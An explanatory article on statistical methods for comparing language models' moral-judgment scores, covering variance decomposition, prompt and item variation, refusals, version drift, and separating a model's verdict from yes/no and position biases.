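# Variance decomposition and measurement invariance for comparing moral judgments across language models

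## What a difference between two models' moral scores can mean

Since at least 2022, researchers have tested large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, with moral questionnaires and dilemmas, many of which psychologists wrote for people. They add up the answers and compare one model's score with another's, or with a human sample's. Two areas of statistics help researchers judge whether such a comparison is valid. Variance decomposition splits the variation in a set of answers into the parts that come from the model, the question, the wording and chance. A questionnaire has measurement invariance if respondents with the same level of a trait answer alike, whichever group they belong to.

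A comparison by Kirgis (2025), *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, shows why both matter. It uses moral foundations theory, which the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and colleagues developed to explain moral disagreement by a small set of intuitions: care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and, in later versions, liberty. Kirgis gave 21 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, DeepSeek and xAI the Moral Foundations Vignettes, short scenes in which somebody violates one foundation. In a loyalty scene, for example, an employee jokes with competitors about how badly his company did last year. The models rated the behaviour in each scene from 0 (not at all wrong) to 4 (extremely wrong). Kirgis subtracted the average rating of a nationally representative American sample from each model's rating and averaged the differences by foundation and by company.

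The models' ratings differed most from people's on loyalty violations, which the models rated less severely, with OpenAI's models giving particularly low ratings. On average, the models rated violations of care, fairness and liberty more severely than people did, and violations of authority and sanctity less severely. Kirgis also looked for the direction along which the models' answers varied most. Loyalty accounted for most of that direction, and OpenAI's models, except GPT-3.5 Turbo, clustered at one end of it.

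### Six explanations for one low score

Kirgis interprets the result as a stable difference in how companies' models weigh the foundations. At least five other things could cause or contribute to a low loyalty score: sampling noise, the wording of the prompt, the choice of vignettes, the answer format, and differences in how models interpret the vignettes.

Sampling noise is the easiest source of difference to deal with. At default settings a model's answer is partly random, so repeating an identical prompt may return a different number. Kirgis used 116 vignettes in seven categories, or roughly sixteen per category, and averaged ten calls per vignette for most models. If a model answers 1 half the time and 2 the other half, the standard deviation is 0.5 for one answer, 0.5/√10 ≈ 0.16 for the mean of ten, and about 0.04 for the mean over sixteen such vignettes. A sizeable gap between companies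 is therefore unlikely to be sampling noise.

For xAI's models and most of OpenAI's, Kirgis took the three most likely answers, multiplied each answer's score by the probability the model assigned to it, and added the results. The published formula does not rescale the three probabilities to total 1, so any probability on other answers counts as a score of zero. This would lower scores for these two companies only. The effect is probably small and would apply to every foundation, but this difference in procedure could account for part of a score difference between companies.

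Wording is harder to rule out because Kirgis used only one wording for each item. An item is one question, statement or dilemma that a model must judge. A prompt variant is one of several wordings or layouts meant to ask the same item with the same meaning. With one variant per item, nobody can separate the item's effect on a score from the effect of its phrasing. The choice of vignettes raises the same problem, because some sixteen scenes represent every disloyal act one could describe. Kirgis names the small sample of responses and questions as the greatest threat to the findings.

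A difference in scores can also come from the response format, such as yes or no, lettered options, a rating scale, or free text. In *Steering LLMs' Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30*, Andersen and Dichas (2026) gave six open-weight models a related questionnaire with two control questions that catch inattentive respondents. Qwen3-8B passed the check with a probability of 99% when 1 was the low end of the scale, but only about 30% when 1 was the high end. Andersen and Dichas interpret this as a sign that the model responds to the digit's position rather than its label.

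The last explanation is that models may be judging different aspects of the same scene. Kirgis suggests that loyalty scenes often set loyalty against honesty, which companies train their models for directly. The employee who jokes about his firm's bad year, for example, is also telling the truth. If OpenAI's models respond to the honesty in such a scene and other models respond to the betrayal, the two sets of ratings measure different things, and the difference between them has no clear interpretation.

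### The instruments

In psychology, a facet is any condition of measurement that the researcher could have chosen differently, such as the items, prompt variants, response formats or repetitions. The common moral instruments fix these facets in different ways.

The oldest of the moral questionnaires regularly used on language models is the MFQ-30, the *Moral Foundations Questionnaire* (2008) by Graham, Haidt and Nosek. Respondents first rate how relevant certain considerations are to their judgments of right and wrong, then how much they agree with statements such as "Respect for authority is something all children need to learn." Both parts use a scale from 0 to 5. Each of the five foundations, which do not include liberty, has six items, and its score is their sum, from 0 to 30. Two further items, one of them about being good at math, are used only to detect respondents who are not paying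 attention.

Even the scoring rule can create a difference. The Norwegian version that Andersen and Dichas used scores each item from 1 to 6, so its sums run from 6 to 36. Norwegians average 26.7 on care and politically moderate Americans 20.2, but the Norwegian scale adds six points, so the difference is only half a point once those are subtracted.

Atari, Haidt and colleagues (2023), in *Morality Beyond the WEIRD*, replaced the MFQ-30 with the MFQ-2, which they developed on data from 25 populations. Respondents rate from 1 to 5 how well each of 36 statements describes them, such as "I think obedience to parents is an important virtue" for authority. The score for each foundation is the mean of its six items. The MFQ-2 has no single counterpart to the MFQ-30's fairness score, because it splits fairness into equality (people should end up with similar shares) and proportionality (shares should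 follow effort). Atari and colleagues separated the two because somebody can care about one and not the other.

The Oxford Utilitarianism Scale measures how far people lean towards utilitarianism, the view that one should always do what maximises well-being overall. In *Beyond Sacrificial Harm*, Kahane, Everett and colleagues (2017) argued that this leaning has two parts. Instrumental harm is a readiness to hurt some people to help more, and impartial beneficence is equal concern for everyone, near or far. One item for instrumental harm states that innocent people must sometimes die "as collateral damage" if this saves more people overall. Respondents answer nine items from 1 to 7, and each part is scored as the mean of its own items, four for harm and five for beneficence. Kahane and colleagues found that the two parts were independent among lay people but closely associated among moral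 philosophers. Answers to the same nine items can therefore be related differently in different populations, and language models may not resemble either group.

Sets of dilemmas have no standard form. Usually the model reads a situation and picks one of two actions, and the score is either the proportion of choices that follow a rule or the proportion that break it. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) instead gives the model pairs of wrongful acts, each pair in both orders, and has it pick the worse act.

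### Averaging over question forms

The early study that took wording seriously for dilemmas was that of Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*. They built 687 scenarios with a clearly preferable action and 680 without one, such as whether to help a terminally ill mother who asks to die, and put them to 28 models. Each scenario went out in six forms: three templates (pick A or B, repeat the preferred action, or say whether one prefers the first action to the second), each with the actions in both orders. For action *a* in scenario *x*, they averaged the probability of choosing *a* over the forms *z*:

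$$\bar p(a \mid x) = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{z=1}^{6} p(a \mid z(x))$$

They called this the marginal action likelihood and pointed out that the equal weights are the analyst's choice, since nobody knows how users would phrase such a question.

Models that behave differently can have the same average score. A model that always picks whichever action comes first chooses to refuse the mother's request with probability 1 in three forms and 0 in the other three, so its average is 0.5. A model that tosses a coin every time also averages 0.5. Scherrer and colleagues distinguished such cases with a consistency measure, which is one minus the average divergence (in bits) between the answers under each form and the overall average. The model that always picks the first option scores 0 on this measure, and the coin-tosser scores 1. On the easy scenarios, they found that several small OpenAI models looked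 uncertain because their answers changed with order and template, whereas small models from Google and BigScience were uncertain whatever the form. Where a model gave no valid answer under some template, they entered 0.5, so a model that refuses to answer can also look undecided.

In 2023, most models were undecided on the hard scenarios, though GPT-4, two Claude models and Google's PaLM 2 had clear preferences and largely shared them. That result is now dated. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) reused the six forms on 302 of the hard scenarios with 22 newer models, and 19 of them leaned towards keeping the moral rule, many of them decisively. They also rewrote the scenarios, for example turning anonymous hostages into the reader's family, and most of the resulting shifts towards breaking the rule were between 5 and 15 percentage points. Each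 rewrite changes something morally relevant, which makes it a new item, so a shift in the answer doesn't indicate a measurement fault the way a shift between prompt variants would.

Scherrer and colleagues averaged results over three hand-made English templates, but that average doesn't show how much a fourth template would change it. The average also combines the effects of order and format. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, varied question direction, printed order and answer labels independently across 20 dilemmas and ten models, so each effect can be estimated separately.

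### Main effects and interactions

A facet distorts a comparison when it shifts the models' scores by different amounts. In the invented ratings below, two models rate two loyalty items from 0 to 4 under two prompt variants.

| Item | Prompt variant | Model A | Model B | A − B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Mean | | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1 |

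A main effect is the difference a factor makes, averaged over all the other factors. The main effect of the model is 2.5 − 1.5 = 1. The prompt also has a main effect of 1, because variant 1 averages (3 + 1 + 3 + 3)/4 = 2.5 and variant 2 averages 1.5. Variant 2 lowers both models' average scores by 1 point, so the choice of variant doesn't affect the comparison, and A leads B by 1 under either one.

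Comparing the two models is safe as long as both get the same prompt. If A gets variant 2 and B gets variant 1, both average 2. This is a practical worry because Huang had to add a line of instruction for only the two Gemini models to get answers that a program could read.

The models differ by 2 points on item 1 and agree on item 2. An interaction is a difference between differences, here 2 − 0 = 2. A researcher who used only item 1 would report a large gap in concern for loyalty, while one who used only item 2 would report none. The average gap of 1 point describes neither item, and two items give little basis for predicting the gap on a third.

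The size of an interaction between model and format depends on the scale used to compare the models. Andersen and Dichas measured the squared distance between each model's profile and the average Norwegian respondent's, adjusted for how much respondents vary. With the scale labels in the usual order, the distance was 5.42 for Gemma 4 and 8.98 for Qwen3-14B. With the labels reversed, the distances were 2.80 and 4.42. Gemma 4 is closer to the Norwegians both times, but the gap falls from 3.56 to 1.62, which looks like a strong interaction. As a ratio, however, Qwen3-14B's distance is 1.66 times Gemma 4's with the usual order and 1.58 times with the labels reversed, which is hardly an interaction at all.

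### Reliability and validity

Concern for loyalty is a construct, the property that a set of items is meant to measure. Statisticians treat it as a latent variable, an unobserved quantity that they infer from the pattern of answers to several items. Among the 1,282 Norwegians in the sample that Andersen and Dichas used, scores for loyalty, authority and purity correlate at 0.64 to 0.67 with one another, and care correlates with fairness at 0.61, which is roughly what moral foundations theory predicts. Kirgis found only part of this pattern across models. Loyalty, authority and sanctity correlated with one another, but care correlated with authority and sanctity and not strongly with fairness. The sample of models is small, so this is at most a hint that care scores may not measure the same thing in models as in humans.

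Reliability is the extent to which a score stays the same when measured again under conditions that should not affect it. Validity is the extent to which the score reflects the construct it is meant to measure. A score can be reliable without being valid. In Andersen and Dichas's early runs, the Norwegian model NorMistral-7B answered "1" to almost every item until they added the word "Answer:" in Norwegian to the end of the prompt. Under the original prompt, its scores would have been almost the same on any day and with any new set of items, but they would have carried no information about morality. Three of the six models failed the attention check, yet their flat answers were close to the human averages, so a reader who saw only the averages would have called them the most human-like.

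OpenAI's low loyalty ratings, or any similar gap, therefore raise two separate questions. The first is whether the difference would recur with other prompts and items, which researchers can answer by varying the facets and estimating how much each one changes the gap. The second is whether the score means the same thing in each model. More prompts and vignettes do not settle this, because it depends on how the answers to different items relate to one another and to what the models do elsewhere. A thousand new loyalty vignettes could confirm that OpenAI's models rate disloyalty leniently, but the reason could still be that the vignettes reward honesty.

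## Choosing what to vary when questioning the models

Before questioning the models, researchers choose which measurement conditions to vary and which to hold constant. They can later estimate only the effects of the conditions they varied, so they need to vary both prompts and items to estimate whether a gap between two models would recur with others.

### From the claim to the design

The first step is to write down the claim and which items and prompts it should cover. "Model A rates disloyalty more leniently than model B" could be about sixteen particular vignettes under one instruction, or about disloyal acts in general, however a user describes them and asks about them. Only the broader claim needs a sample of items and a sample of prompts.

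The next step is to list the facets that could affect the answers. Besides items, wordings, response formats and repetitions, the list should include the language, any persona the prompt assigns, the reasoning setting and the date. It should also include whether the instructions appear in the user's message or in the system prompt, a separate text that developers put before the user's message.

For each facet, researchers then decide whether its levels are fixed or random. Levels are fixed if the claim covers only them, and random if they represent a larger set. In a comparison of two named models, the models are fixed. Items and prompt variants are usually random, because researchers want conclusions that hold beyond the particular items and wordings they used. Response formats are usually fixed, because there are few of them and they are not interchangeable.

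The choice of what to vary changes what the error bars mean. Huang computed intervals by resampling the dilemmas while keeping the question forms fixed, so the intervals show how the results might change with other dilemmas under the same forms. Each estimate uses at most 18 dilemmas. The study's 1.35 million calls make the figure for each dilemma more stable but don't increase the number of dilemmas.

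The fourth step is to cross the facets, which means combining every level of each facet with every level of the others. Two models, 20 vignettes, five prompt variants and two formats give 400 combinations, and three repetitions of each make 1,200 calls. If that costs too much, a facet can be held at a single level, provided the claim is limited to that level.

Finally, researchers should log every call with its full prompt, raw answer (including refusals and unreadable replies), exact model identifier, date, sampling temperature and reasoning setting.

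### What a crossed design separates

In a nested design, the levels of one facet occur only inside one level of another, for example when every vignette comes with its own instruction. To see what this costs, write the answer of model *m* to item *i* under prompt variant *p* as a sum:

$$Y_{mip} = \mu + M_m + I_i + P_p + (MI)_{mi} + (MP)_{mp} + (IP)_{ip} + (MIP)_{mip} + e_{mip}$$

Here μ is the overall average, single letters are main effects, combined letters are interactions, and *e* is the noise of a single call. If models A and B answer the same items under variant 1 only, the gap between their averages is

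$$\bar Y_{A1} - \bar Y_{B1} = (M_A - M_B) + \left[(MP)_{A1} - (MP)_{B1}\right] + \text{item interactions} + \text{noise}$$

The main effect of the variant has dropped out because both models got the same one, but the term in square brackets remains. That term is the difference in how the two models react to this variant. Suppose A scores 0.6 points above B under variant 1 and 0.2 points below B under variant 2. A researcher who used only variant 1 would report that A leads by 0.6 points, while one who tested both models on both variants would report an average lead of 0.2 points and a gap that changes sign between variants.

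| Design | What it cannot tell apart |
|---|---|
| One variant for all items and models | The models' general difference and their different reactions to that variant |
| A different variant for each item, the same for all models | Reactions to the item and reactions to its wording |
| A different variant for each model | The model and the wording |
| Fully crossed, one call per combination | The three-way interaction and sampling noise |
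| Fully crossed, two or more calls per combination | All of these effects can be estimated separately |

### Why repetition does not replace prompt variation

Repeating an identical prompt reduces one source of error only. If the gap between two models varies across prompt variants with standard deviation σ_p, and the noise in a single measurement of the gap has standard deviation σ_e, then with *P* variants and *R* repetitions of each, the standard error of the average gap (leaving the items aside) is

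$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_p^2}{P} + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{P R}}$$

If the standard deviation is 0.3 between prompt variants (σ_p) and 0.5 between repetitions of the same variant (σ_e), one variant with 100 repetitions gives a standard error of √(0.09 + 0.0025) ≈ 0.30. Even a million repetitions of that variant would leave the error at 0.30. Ten variants with 10 repetitions each also take 100 queries, but they reduce the error to √(0.009 + 0.0025) ≈ 0.11.

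Aksoy (2024), in *Whose Morality Do They Speak?*, used a design of the first kind. Four models (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral NeMo 12B) each answered the 36 items of the MFQ-2 100 times in each of eight languages. Each language had one official translation of the items and one machine-translated instruction, which native speakers checked. A difference between the Japanese and English scores may therefore come from the language or from that one translation of the instruction.

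The 100 repetitions cut the sampling noise to a tenth of its level in a single run and made the test statistics very large. For care, the F statistic, which compares the variation between groups with the variation within them, was 3,264.5 for the effect of the model and 445.8 for the interaction of model and language. If the differences stayed the same, F would grow roughly in proportion to the number of repetitions, so 1,000 runs would have made it about ten times larger. These values establish that the differences would recur if someone ran the same prompts again, but not whether they would appear with other prompts.

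Aksoy also compared four languages from Western, industrialised societies (English, French, Spanish and Russian) with four others. GPT-3.5 Turbo averaged 4.70 on care in the first group and 4.07 in the second, and a test that counted every run as an independent observation gave t = 19.6. But a claim about cultures generalises over languages, and each group has only four. If each language counted once, t could be as low as 1.7, depending on how much of the published spread is between languages.

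Aksoy suggests that future studies tailor the instructions to each model. This might produce better answers, but it would also pair each wording with only one model. It is safer to write instructions suited to each model and give all of them to every model.

Huang had models rate the acceptability of actions under 24 logically equivalent question forms, then split the variance among the resulting estimates into repetition noise and differences between forms. In the median configuration, repetition noise accounted for 9.8% of the variance and question form for 90.2%. Noise reached only 27.9% in the noisiest configuration, and four in ten repeated questions got the same answer every time, even though the sampling was random. A few repetitions are still necessary to estimate how much of a change between prompts is chance, but beyond that, adding prompts and items is more useful than adding repetitions.

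### Prompt effects beside the effect under study

A prompt effect of half a scale point may be negligible or may invalidate a study, depending on the size of the difference the study is designed to detect. In *The Unsampled Truth*, Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026) measured both prompt effects and the differences they wanted to detect, those between personas, in one crossed design. They told a model to answer as one of five described people, so its answers should depend on the persona and the item's meaning. They wrote or collected five equivalent variants of each of four prompt components: the wording of the persona, the task instruction, the wording of the item, and the symbols for the answer options (1–5, I–V, A–E, a–e or x1–x5).

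This gives 5⁴ = 625 equivalent prompts per persona and item. Schwager and colleagues ran all of them on 13 open-weight models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen, Ministral and Gemma families. They used the 44-item Big Five Inventory, which is a standard personality test, and the Short Dark Triad, which covers narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy.

For each prompt they recorded the probabilities that the model gave to the five options, and they compared these distributions by the 1-Wasserstein distance. This is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where work is the probability moved times the number of scale steps. With *F* and *G* as the cumulative probabilities up to option *k*, it is

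$$W_1 = \sum_{k=1}^{4} |F(k) - G(k)|$$

If a model always answers 2 under one prompt and always answers 4 under another, the distance between its answers under the two prompts is 2. If it instead answers 3 half the time and 4 half the time under the first prompt, the distance is 0.5.

On the Big Five Inventory, the average difference between answers to two equivalent prompts ranged from 0.50 steps for the 3-billion-parameter Ministral to 1.05 for the smallest Qwen. Consistency increased with model size in the Llama and Qwen families but decreased in Ministral and Gemma. In most models, changing the instruction or the option symbols shifted the answers more than paraphrasing the persona or the item did. Some small models' answers shifted little only because the models failed to take the changed component into account.

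To set these effects against the persona's, Schwager and colleagues computed a distance-based R² for each component, the share of the total variation in the answer distributions that its levels explain. The artifact share of explained variation (ASV) is then

$$\text{ASV} = \frac{\sum_{k \in A} R^2_k}{\sum_{k \in A} R^2_k + R^2_{\text{persona}}}$$

where *A* holds the four components that should make no difference. If the persona explains 20% of the variation and the four components explain 15%, 10%, 3% and 2%, the artifact share is 30/(30 + 20) = 60%. The other half of the variation does not enter the formula.

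In the smallest models, the personas explained almost none of the variance. Their effect grew with model size, but some items had an artifact share above 50% even at 14 billion parameters. However, the share depends on what is varied. It would be higher if the five personas had similar personalities, or if *A* included another component that had an effect. Schwager and colleagues concede that their persona descriptions may say too little about the traits that the tests measure.

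The artifact share also doesn't measure how much instructions distort comparisons between personas. An instruction that raises every persona's answers by half a step increases the share but leaves the differences between personas unchanged. An instruction that moves some personas more than others does distort the comparison, but this effect is an interaction, which the formula omits. Schwager and colleagues attribute much of the unexplained variation to interactions between components. To compare models with this method, researchers would have to replace the personas with models and report the interactions between model and prompt separately.

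The results come from personality tests, not moral ones, and from small models with reasoning switched off. The probabilities are for the start of the answer, which can differ from what a model writes when it answers at length. The method would work equally well with repeated sampling, but these results don't establish that prompt effects would be as large in bigger models or in free text.

### Moral verdicts on rewritten stories

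Similar prompt effects appear in moral judgments by larger models. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) used 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrote the posts in eleven ways. Four models that have since been superseded (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B) then blamed the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one, or gave no verdict.

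Small edits, such as removing a sentence or changing the weather, altered 7.5% of verdicts. Retelling the story in the third person, or in the first person without the forum's jargon, altered 24.3%. Six short additions meant to sway the verdict, such as a remark that friends had taken the narrator's side, altered 10.8%. Verdicts were least stable for posts on which the model's answers already varied between runs of the original text.

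van Nuenen and Sachdeva regard the small edits as harmless, because 8.3% of the original posts got differing verdicts across three identical runs. The two percentages are not quite comparable. Three runs give a model more chances to disagree with itself than one new verdict compared with the majority of three. If two verdicts compete, the three-run figure is between one and a half and three times as high as the rate of chance flips in that comparison. The fair benchmark is therefore about 3% to 5.5%, and small edits seem to have some effect beyond noise.

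They also varied how the task was presented. On 100 original posts, asking for the explanation before the verdict changed 22.8% of verdicts, and moving the same instructions into the system prompt changed 22.5%. Moving the instructions changed 39% of GPT-4.1's verdicts but only 11% of Claude 3.7's, which suggests that where the instructions appear could affect a comparison of these two models. Four reasoning models still changed 19.4% of their verdicts in the wider sample of 1,200 original and rewritten posts.

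van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that the set-up of the task matters more than anything done to the story. Part of that contrast comes from the sample. They chose the posts for the task experiment so that four kinds of verdict were equally common, whereas in the full collection 55.6% of verdicts blamed the other party, which was the most stable verdict. The experiment therefore contained more posts that were easy to tip.

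Moral questions may also be more sensitive to prompts than factual ones. Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, put seven kinds of prompt change to models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. Three of their datasets have correct answers (MMLU, ARC and CulturalBench) and three ask for opinions or values (the Political Compass Test, ValueBench and the World Values Survey). For each item they took the share of variants that gave the most common answer:

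$$C_i = \frac{\max_y n_i(y)}{N_i}$$

where *n_i(y)* counts the variants with answer *y* and *N_i* counts all valid variants. If a model answers "agree" under four of five variants, *C* is 0.8. The average was 0.849 for factual questions and 0.787 for opinions.

The gap in consistency between factual and opinion questions depended heavily on the kind of change. Replacing words with near-synonyms gave consistency scores of 0.938 and 0.933, while changing the layout gave 0.873 and 0.743. A researcher who tested only synonyms would have found the models about equally dependable on facts and opinions. Reordering the options reduced consistency most for both kinds of question. Models also differed in which changes affected them, and the interaction between model and prompt type was strongly significant (χ² = 616.7 on 18 degrees of freedom). The study used value surveys and forced the models to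 choose an option, so its figures may not apply to moral dilemmas or free-text answers.

### When two prompts ask the same thing

All these results assume that the variants mean the same thing. Researchers usually check this by having people read them. In van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study, two reviewers examined 100 rewritten posts. Both judged that every post kept the central conflict, and 94% passed every check, including whether the text still sounded natural.

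But keeping the central conflict is a weak requirement. One of the rewrites replaced the forum's question, whether the narrator is "the asshole", with "Am I at fault?". These questions can have different answers, since somebody can behave obnoxiously without being at fault, or be at fault through an honest mistake. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva acknowledge that a change of narrator may also alter how deliberate an act seems. Some of the changed verdicts may therefore be reasonable, so the 24.3% is an upper limit on the error from retelling. Adding sentences meant to sway the verdict creates a new item, because what friends think could be evidence about the narrator's conduct.

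Schwager and colleagues accept that nobody can prove equivalence for every variant, but they have a good argument that changes in meaning do not explain their findings. Paraphrases, which are the most likely to change the meaning, usually had the smallest effects, while option symbols, which have no moral or psychological content, had some of the largest.

A stricter procedure would take paraphrases from a set that others have validated, as Schwager and colleagues did for the items, and have raters say what each variant asks without seeing the original. It would also give the variants to people and check whether their average answer changes. These checks should come before the models answer, because discarding variants afterwards for changing the scores would remove the effect under study.

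Measured prompt sensitivity also depends on how researchers count a change. Hua and colleagues (2025), cited by Schwager and colleagues, argue that studies overstate sensitivity by requiring exactly matching answers or by relying on token probabilities. Kamal and colleagues' measure is open to the first objection because a move from "agree" to "strongly agree" counts as much as a move to "disagree". Opinion scales have many more of these neighbouring answers than factual questions do, so the scoring could explain part of the gap between the two.

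The Wasserstein distance answers the first objection because it counts a one-step move as one step, but the second still applies to Schwager and colleagues because they use token probabilities. In van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study, 42% of the changed verdicts did not change whether the narrator was blamed. Counting only the changes that did would reduce the overall rate for rewritten stories from 12.4% to about 7%, so strict matching exaggerates instability but does not account for all of it. The looser criterion would also favour some models over others, because it would exclude 72% of GPT-4.1's changes but only 22% of Qwen's.

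### Refusals and missing answers

If models refuse different items, their averages cover different sets of items. Suppose two models would both rate four acts 4, 4, 1 and 1, but one of them refuses to rate the first two. Their averages are then 2.5 and 1, although they agree on every item they both answered.

In Huang's study, most Claude configurations refused almost all questions about two dilemmas involving a vet, while GPT-5.6 Luna always answered them. Huang left both dilemmas out of the main comparison so that every model was compared on the same 18. This keeps the comparison fair but limits it to questions that all the models will answer, so reports should give the refusal rate as a separate result beside the scores. The refusal rate can also depend on the settings. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused at least 471 of 480 rating questions about the vet at two reasoning settings and none at a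 third.

Wrongly rejecting answers as unreadable can also distort a comparison. For Sonnet 4.6 at maximum reasoning effort, Huang's strict parser rejected 2,400 answers to yes/no questions, and all but one were legible but had unexpected punctuation or emphasis. The parser accepted more answers on dilemmas where the model had a strong view (r = 0.50), so dropping the rejected answers would have made the model look more decided than it was. Researchers should read a sample of rejected answers before treating them as missing.

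Telling models not to refuse hides the problem of refusals without solving it. Aksoy told the models not to apologise and never to use words such as "cannot" or "unable", so some of the scores may come from questions the models would otherwise have declined to answer. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva removed the instruction to choose a verdict and sent only the story, 21% of the replies to original posts gave no verdict, and the share of verdicts against the narrator in the protocol sample fell from 38.2% to 9.2%. The exact figures are uncertain because another model classified the replies, and two people who checked a sample agreed with each other on only 66.1% of it. Still, forcing a choice seems to produce many verdicts that the models would not give unprompted.

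### Dates, versions and reasoning settings

Companies host most large models on their own servers, and a model's behaviour can change while its name stays the same. Anthropic states that the identifier for Claude Sonnet 4.6 refers to a fixed snapshot whose weights and configuration it does not update. But Huang found that a measure of the model's preference for the first printed option fell by 0.091 over seven weeks, and that the model began to refuse the dilemmas about the vet in the same period. This finding covers only one model, and the cause cannot be determined from the shift alone.

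Other models were steadier on average. When Huang sent identical prompts to Claude Haiku 4.5 four weeks apart, 97.5% of the answers matched, and 98.8% matched for Claude Sonnet 4.5 after two weeks. Only 85.6% matched for GPT-5.6 Luna after three to fourteen days, but the changes nearly cancelled out, and its average position moved by 0.001. To establish drift, researchers therefore have to compare changes in answers over time with the changes between repetitions on a single day.

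If one model answers in July and another in August, date and model are confounded. In Huang's data, the maximum-effort run of Sonnet 4.6 took place about two weeks after the runs at other settings, so any difference between them may come from the setting or the date. Researchers can avoid this problem by sending calls to all the models in mixed order over the same days. They can also repeat a fixed set of prompts at the start and end of the collection to check whether the answers changed. To support a claim meant to hold beyond the collection period, they need to test all the models again on at least one more date.

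Reasoning settings need the same care, because the requested setting may not match how much the model actually reasons. Sonnet 4.6 at low effort produced no reasoning on 96.5% of calls. With a budget of 8,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), it typically used seven for reasoning, compared with 656 at maximum effort. Someone reading a log that recorded only the settings would expect a large difference between low effort and the 8,000-token budget, but there was almost none.

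The log should also record the software that sends the prompts, since it may add text that the researcher never sees. Huang first questioned Gemini 3 Flash through a client program that added context, then sent the prompts directly. On a scale from −1 to 1, the model's position on a dilemma differed by 0.335 on average between the two routes. By comparison, Sonnet 4.5's positions differed by 0.13 on average from the mean of all the configurations in the study.

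## Separating the moral verdict from the form of the answer

Many moral tests end in a yes/no question, and a model may give the same answer to that question and to its opposite. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) gave dilemmas to language models and to people, and varied the closing question so that "yes" to one version meant the same as "no" to the other. For a dilemma about an endowment, they asked either whether one approves of a course of action or whether one opposes it. For other dilemmas, they rewrote the whole question. Most of the models leaned towards "no" under both versions, so their decision depended on which version they got. The human participants showed no such lean.

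When a prompt ends with "answer yes or no", the answer "no" expresses a rejection, but it is also a specific word and the last option listed. A model could favor "no" for any of these three reasons. Repeating the same question doesn't show which one applies, because all three are present every time.

The same ambiguity affects tests of omission bias, the tendency to judge harm done by acting more harshly than equal harm done by not acting. *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses two versions of each of 218 situations. In one version of an example, a friend waits for instructions, and the model decides whether to have him put down an injured deer. In the other, the friend is about to do it, and the model decides whether to stop him. The paper counts "no" to both as omission bias, because the model chooses not to intervene each time. The rate of omission bias on this measure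 ranged from 6% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 55% for Gemma 3 12B.

But not acting is always "no" in this design, so a model that favours the word "no" would get the same score. Gemini 2.0 Flash answered "yes" to both versions in 23% of situations, which could reflect a preference for intervening or for the word "yes". A question in which "yes" means not acting, such as "Will you let your friend carry on?", would help to separate the two.

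### Splitting the answer into its parts

Huang crossed the conditions that the usual question confounds. Of the 20 dilemmas, 19 use story texts taken word for word from Cheung and colleagues. Each dilemma offers a choice between accepting some harm for a better overall result and keeping a moral rule. The main results cover the 18 dilemmas that do not involve a vet. Huang tested ten models in 23 configurations. About 1.2 million of the 1.35 million calls were forced choices between two answers.

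The basic unit is a flip pair, two prompts that differ in one word: "Do you APPROVE" the harmful course, and "Do you OPPOSE" it. Let *p₊* be the share of answers that favour the course when "yes" favours it, and *p₋* the share that favour it when "no" does. Then

$$z = p_+ + p_- - 1, \qquad b = p_+ - p_-$$

The stance *z* runs from −1 (always against the course) to 1 (always for it). The bias *b* is −1 for a model that always answers "no" and 1 for a model that always answers "yes".

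Suppose a model answers "yes" to the approve question 30% of the time, so *p₊* = 0.3, and "no" to the oppose question 80% of the time, so *p₋* = 0.8. Its stance is 0.3 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.1, and its bias is 0.3 − 0.8 = −0.5. A researcher who asked only the first question would report 30% support for the course, and one who asked only the second would report 80%. The model is close to undecided about the course but leans heavily towards answering "no" to either question.

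The next step is to repeat the pair with the options in reverse, "answer no or yes". Suppose *b* is now −0.2. The average of the two biases no longer depends on position, since each word came last once, and half their difference is the effect of position:

$$b_{\text{word}} = \frac{-0.5 + (-0.2)}{2} = -0.35, \qquad b_{\text{position}} = \frac{-0.5 - (-0.2)}{2} = -0.15$$

The two add up to the original −0.5, which Huang calls the apparent bias. A negative position term means the model is more likely to choose whichever option comes last.

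The word term still mixes two things, because "no" is both a word and a rejection. Huang therefore replaced the words with arbitrary labels. The prompt tells the model to answer "A" for yes or "B" for no, and in other versions "B" for yes or "A" for no. With two verbs, two assignments of the letters and two printed orders, there are eight prompts per dilemma. If *yₖ* is the share of affirmative answers to prompt *k*, the verdict attachment is

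$$v = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{k=1}^{8}(2y_k - 1)$$

The model's verdict on the dilemma cancels out of this average, because affirming means approval in half the prompts and opposition in the other half. Any preference for a letter or a position cancels out too. The average therefore measures only the model's tendency to affirm whatever the question proposes. If the model affirms 60% of the time on average, *v* is 0.2.

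### Two models that a balanced audit ranks misleadingly

The contrast between Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, both with reasoning off, shows why the last step matters.

| Measure | Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Apparent bias, "yes" printed first | −0.91 | −0.08 |
| Word term | −0.70 | −0.03 |
| Position term | −0.21 | −0.05 |
| Verdict attachment, letters A and B | +0.04 | +0.42 |

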